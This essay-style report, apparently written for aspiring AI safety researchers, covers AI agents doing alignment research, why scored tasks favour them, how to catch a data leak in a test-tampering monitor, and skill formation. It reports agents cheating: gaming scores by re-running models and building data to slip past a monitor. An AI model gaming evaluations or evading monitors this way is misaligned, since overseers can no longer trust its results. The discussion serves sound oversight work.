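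In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports. This means Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the work, and Anthropic found no area in which it works without people. The share Claude leads started at under 1% in February according to Mint, or 1% in March according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic based these estimates on internal records such as Slack messages, and it benefits commercially if people think Claude is capable.

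Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which users typically made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for users who knew more about the subject.

### Research with and without a score

The model that failed in those two projects succeeded at a different kind of research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five Opus 4.8 agents try to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Each agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes, received a score based on three to five benchmarks, and repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

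The score is the geometric mean, across benchmarks, of the fraction of the gap to perfect performance that the method closes. If a method closes 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 27% but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore cannot score well by improving on only some of the benchmarks.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose methods. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%, according to Anthropic. At about $4 per agent-hour, a team of five agents would cost roughly $130 to beat the best human idea, not counting GPUs, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time.

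The comparison favours the agents because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods all had a true score of 50% on a 200-question benchmark, the standard error would be √(0.25/200), or about 3.5 points, and the luckiest method would typically score about 2.6 standard errors, or 9 points, too high. Averaging several benchmarks reduces this error. Chen and colleagues also tested the winning methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and they beat the untrained model on all ten problems.

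| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reduce a known problem in a small model | Answer an unpublished paper's central question |
| Feedback during the work | A numerical score after every attempt | Written reviews from AI tools |
| Final judge | Unseen benchmarks and automated audits | Authors of the original paper |
| Result | Beat the best human idea on all seven problems compared | 2 and 1 out of 6 |

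The software around the agents differed too, but the tasks probably explain most of the contrast. An agent that gets a score can make up for mediocre ideas by testing a lot of them. The agents in the two open-ended projects had no score, so they had to decide for themselves whether an approach was worth continuing, and they did this badly. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their API credit unspent.

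The evidence of failure comes from only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced their interpretation. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

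An earlier success also depended on a score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The researchers scored methods by how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of the gap, while two people working for about a week closed 23%. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

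Designing good scoring rules therefore becomes a more valuable skill. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Their safeguard for the models' general abilities could also miss a drop of up to 11 to 13 points. The models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop is within the margin of error, but a decline in all ten cases is unlikely to be chance. Someone has to notice such drops and decide whether they are acceptable. Someone also has to find problems that have no benchmark yet, since agents of this kind would have nothing to optimise.

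### Checking an agent's experiment

Employers told MATS in late 2025 that senior engineers use AI tools far more effectively than juniors. Senior engineers recognise badly designed code and tell the AI system how to fix it, while juniors often accept code that someone later has to rewrite. The corresponding skill in research is noticing when a result that looks good is false.

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to build a monitor that detects when a coding model has tampered with its tests. The agent collects 2,000 transcripts by having the model attempt 200 tasks 10 times each. The model tampers in half of them. The agent trains a classifier on 1,600 transcripts and tests it on the remaining 400. It reports 90% accuracy and says that the training and test sets do not overlap.

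That is true of the transcripts but not of the tasks. The agent divided the transcripts at random, so almost every task in the test set also has runs in the training set. The model tampered in nine runs out of 10 on 100 of the tasks, and in one run out of 10 on the other 100. A classifier that only memorises which tasks usually involve tampering will therefore be right 90% of the time, without using anything the model did in a particular run.

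Four checks would reveal the leak:

| Check | Result | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Predict each task's usual outcome and ignore the run | 90% accuracy | The reported score does not require detecting tampering |
| Count the tasks that appear in both sets | All 179 tasks in the test set are also in the training set | Information can leak through the tasks |
| Shuffle the labels among the 10 runs of each task, then retrain | Still about 90% | The score does not depend on what happened in each run |
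| Keep all runs of a task on the same side, then retrain | 58% on 40 new tasks | The leak produced most of the score |

The labels have to be shuffled within each task. A common version of this check shuffles all the labels together, which destroys the link between tasks and tampering. Here it would give about 50%, and a reviewer might wrongly conclude that nothing had leaked.

The remaining 58% may also be luck. If the classifier gives the same answer for every run of a new task, it gets either 90% or 10% of them right. Its accuracy across 40 tasks would typically vary around 50% by about 6 points (0.4/√40). The 400 test transcripts come from only 40 tasks, so the result is less certain than the number of transcripts suggests. The researcher has no good evidence yet that the monitor works, and needs more tasks to find out.

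An AI reviewer might also catch the leak. In the two open-ended projects, AI reviewers raised many of the flaws that the human experts considered most serious, but they also listed many minor ones, and the agents gave all the flaws similar weight. Some leaks are deliberate. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 10 of the 39, an agent had built training data that copied a benchmark's format while trying to get past the monitor. In 26 of the 39, an agent had re-run the same model, hoping to score higher by chance.

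Their defences suggest what a careful reviewer can set up in advance. The operating system blocked the agents from accessing the unseen test data, a monitor read the code before training began, and the agents had to write a description of each method before seeing its result. For the tampering monitor, a few lines of code could stop the job whenever a task appears in both sets.

People cannot check everything by hand. Anthropic says that human review of code has become a bottleneck. According to Mint, one of the company's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people. Reviewers therefore also need to know which results to check closely.

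### Does execution lose value?

Judgment could become more important as agents speed up coding and experiments. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, with 70 spent coding and running experiments and 30 spent on judgment, meaning choosing questions, checking results and deciding what to do next. If agents cut the 70 hours to 7, the project takes 37 hours, and judgment takes up 81% of them. Making the agents ten times faster again would save only 6.3 more hours, while a researcher who needed a third less time for judgment would save 10. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which Anthropic uses to explain its review bottleneck.

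Employers interviewed by MATS expected demand for junior technical execution to fall within two to five years. They thought research taste, strategic judgment, skill in working with people and the ability to direct AI systems would matter more. These are forecasts, and the same employers still mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly.

Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets performed about equally well, so human judgment about which method to try may add little when there is a good way to score results. Judgment about what to measure and which results to trust is more likely to gain value.

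Some knowledge of execution loses value more slowly than the rest. The ability to read code critically may stay useful longer than the ability to write it quickly. For example, a researcher who checks a tampering monitor doesn't have to write the training script, but has to know how a random split works and why ten runs of one task are not ten independent observations.

### Does skipping execution harm judgment?

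People who delegate coding to AI from the start may never learn to suspect code, if that skill comes from writing faulty code themselves. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) gives this concern some support. Participants solved logic puzzles in three phases, with AI help available only in the second. In the last phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 puzzles a minute, and those who had not asked solved 3.86, about 13% more. Participants chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more often. People also did worse afterwards without AI than their performance with it suggested.

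*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025 and measured how closely each person's practice matched a pattern linked to AI use. A closer match was associated with slower growth in skill among users with no link to the teams for two elite programming competitions, but not among users with such a link. Some of those who had joined since AI tools became common and reached the university competition had shifted towards the pattern while performing better without AI. The paper suggests that qualifying for these contests filters out people who use AI in place of practice and admits those who use it to practise more. The data are observational, so they cannot show whether the habits or the talent came first.

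*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled experiments repeatedly find that AI help improves performance on the task at hand, while later unaided ability stays flat or falls. The results vary a lot with how the help is designed. The paper does not claim that AI is eroding learning on a large scale, because controlled studies are too small to show that and data from AI products do not record what users learn.

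None of these studies involved alignment researchers, and solving puzzles faster is not the same as judging experiments better. AI could also help newcomers learn judgment faster, since someone whose agent runs three experiments a day sees many more outcomes than someone who spends a week on each. That helps only if they predict each result and investigate the surprises. In the June essay, an Anthropic employee described the alternative, writing that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

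A newcomer can combine both kinds of practice by writing the first version of an unfamiliar method by hand and delegating later ones. Another exercise is to have an agent produce five analyses with a data leak or bug planted in one, then try to find it. This trains checking directly and takes less time than making every mistake oneself.

Employers have less reason to pay for training junior researchers if AI agents can do the work that juniors used to do. Each organization saves money by hiring only people who already have good judgment, but the field then trains fewer such people. Senior researchers are already the field's scarcest resource, according to MATS's interviews.

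### Will AI take over judgment too?

Anthropic tested models' research judgment on 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. Each model was given only the work up to that moment and suggested what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's decision. It chose the suggestion of Claude Opus 4.5 51% of the time and that of Claude Mythos Preview, released about five months later, 64% of the time.

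Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had gone wrong. At 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong decision, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If a share w of someone's decisions are weak, the model's suggestion would be better in

0.64w + 0.20(1 − w)

of cases, which exceeds half only when w is above 68%. By this measure, the model would be a better guide than a researcher who goes wrong more than two-thirds of the time, and a worse guide than most. It could still help as a second opinion, but the researcher would need the judgment to know when to take its advice. The test also relies on Claude to recognise good research decisions, which is part of what it is supposed to measure.

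Developers may find it easier to train judgment than these figures suggest. In the two open-ended projects, the AI reviewers never accepted an agent's paper when they served as the agents' own critics, and human experts agreed. If such reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could reward agents for satisfying them. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. A proper test would also include good papers.

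Anthropic suggests that AI systems may eventually acquire research taste, as they did the ability to explain jokes. It also says it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce the judgment needed to choose problems. Given how fast Anthropic's other measures have changed, a newcomer would be unwise to assume that AI will lack this judgment for their whole career.

If AI systems learn to design their own successors, Anthropic expects people to move most of their effort to oversight and verification. The skill of finding a leak like the one in the tampering monitor is therefore more likely to stay useful than the skill of writing training scripts faster. But it will stay useful only as long as people can follow the AI systems' work well enough to check it.
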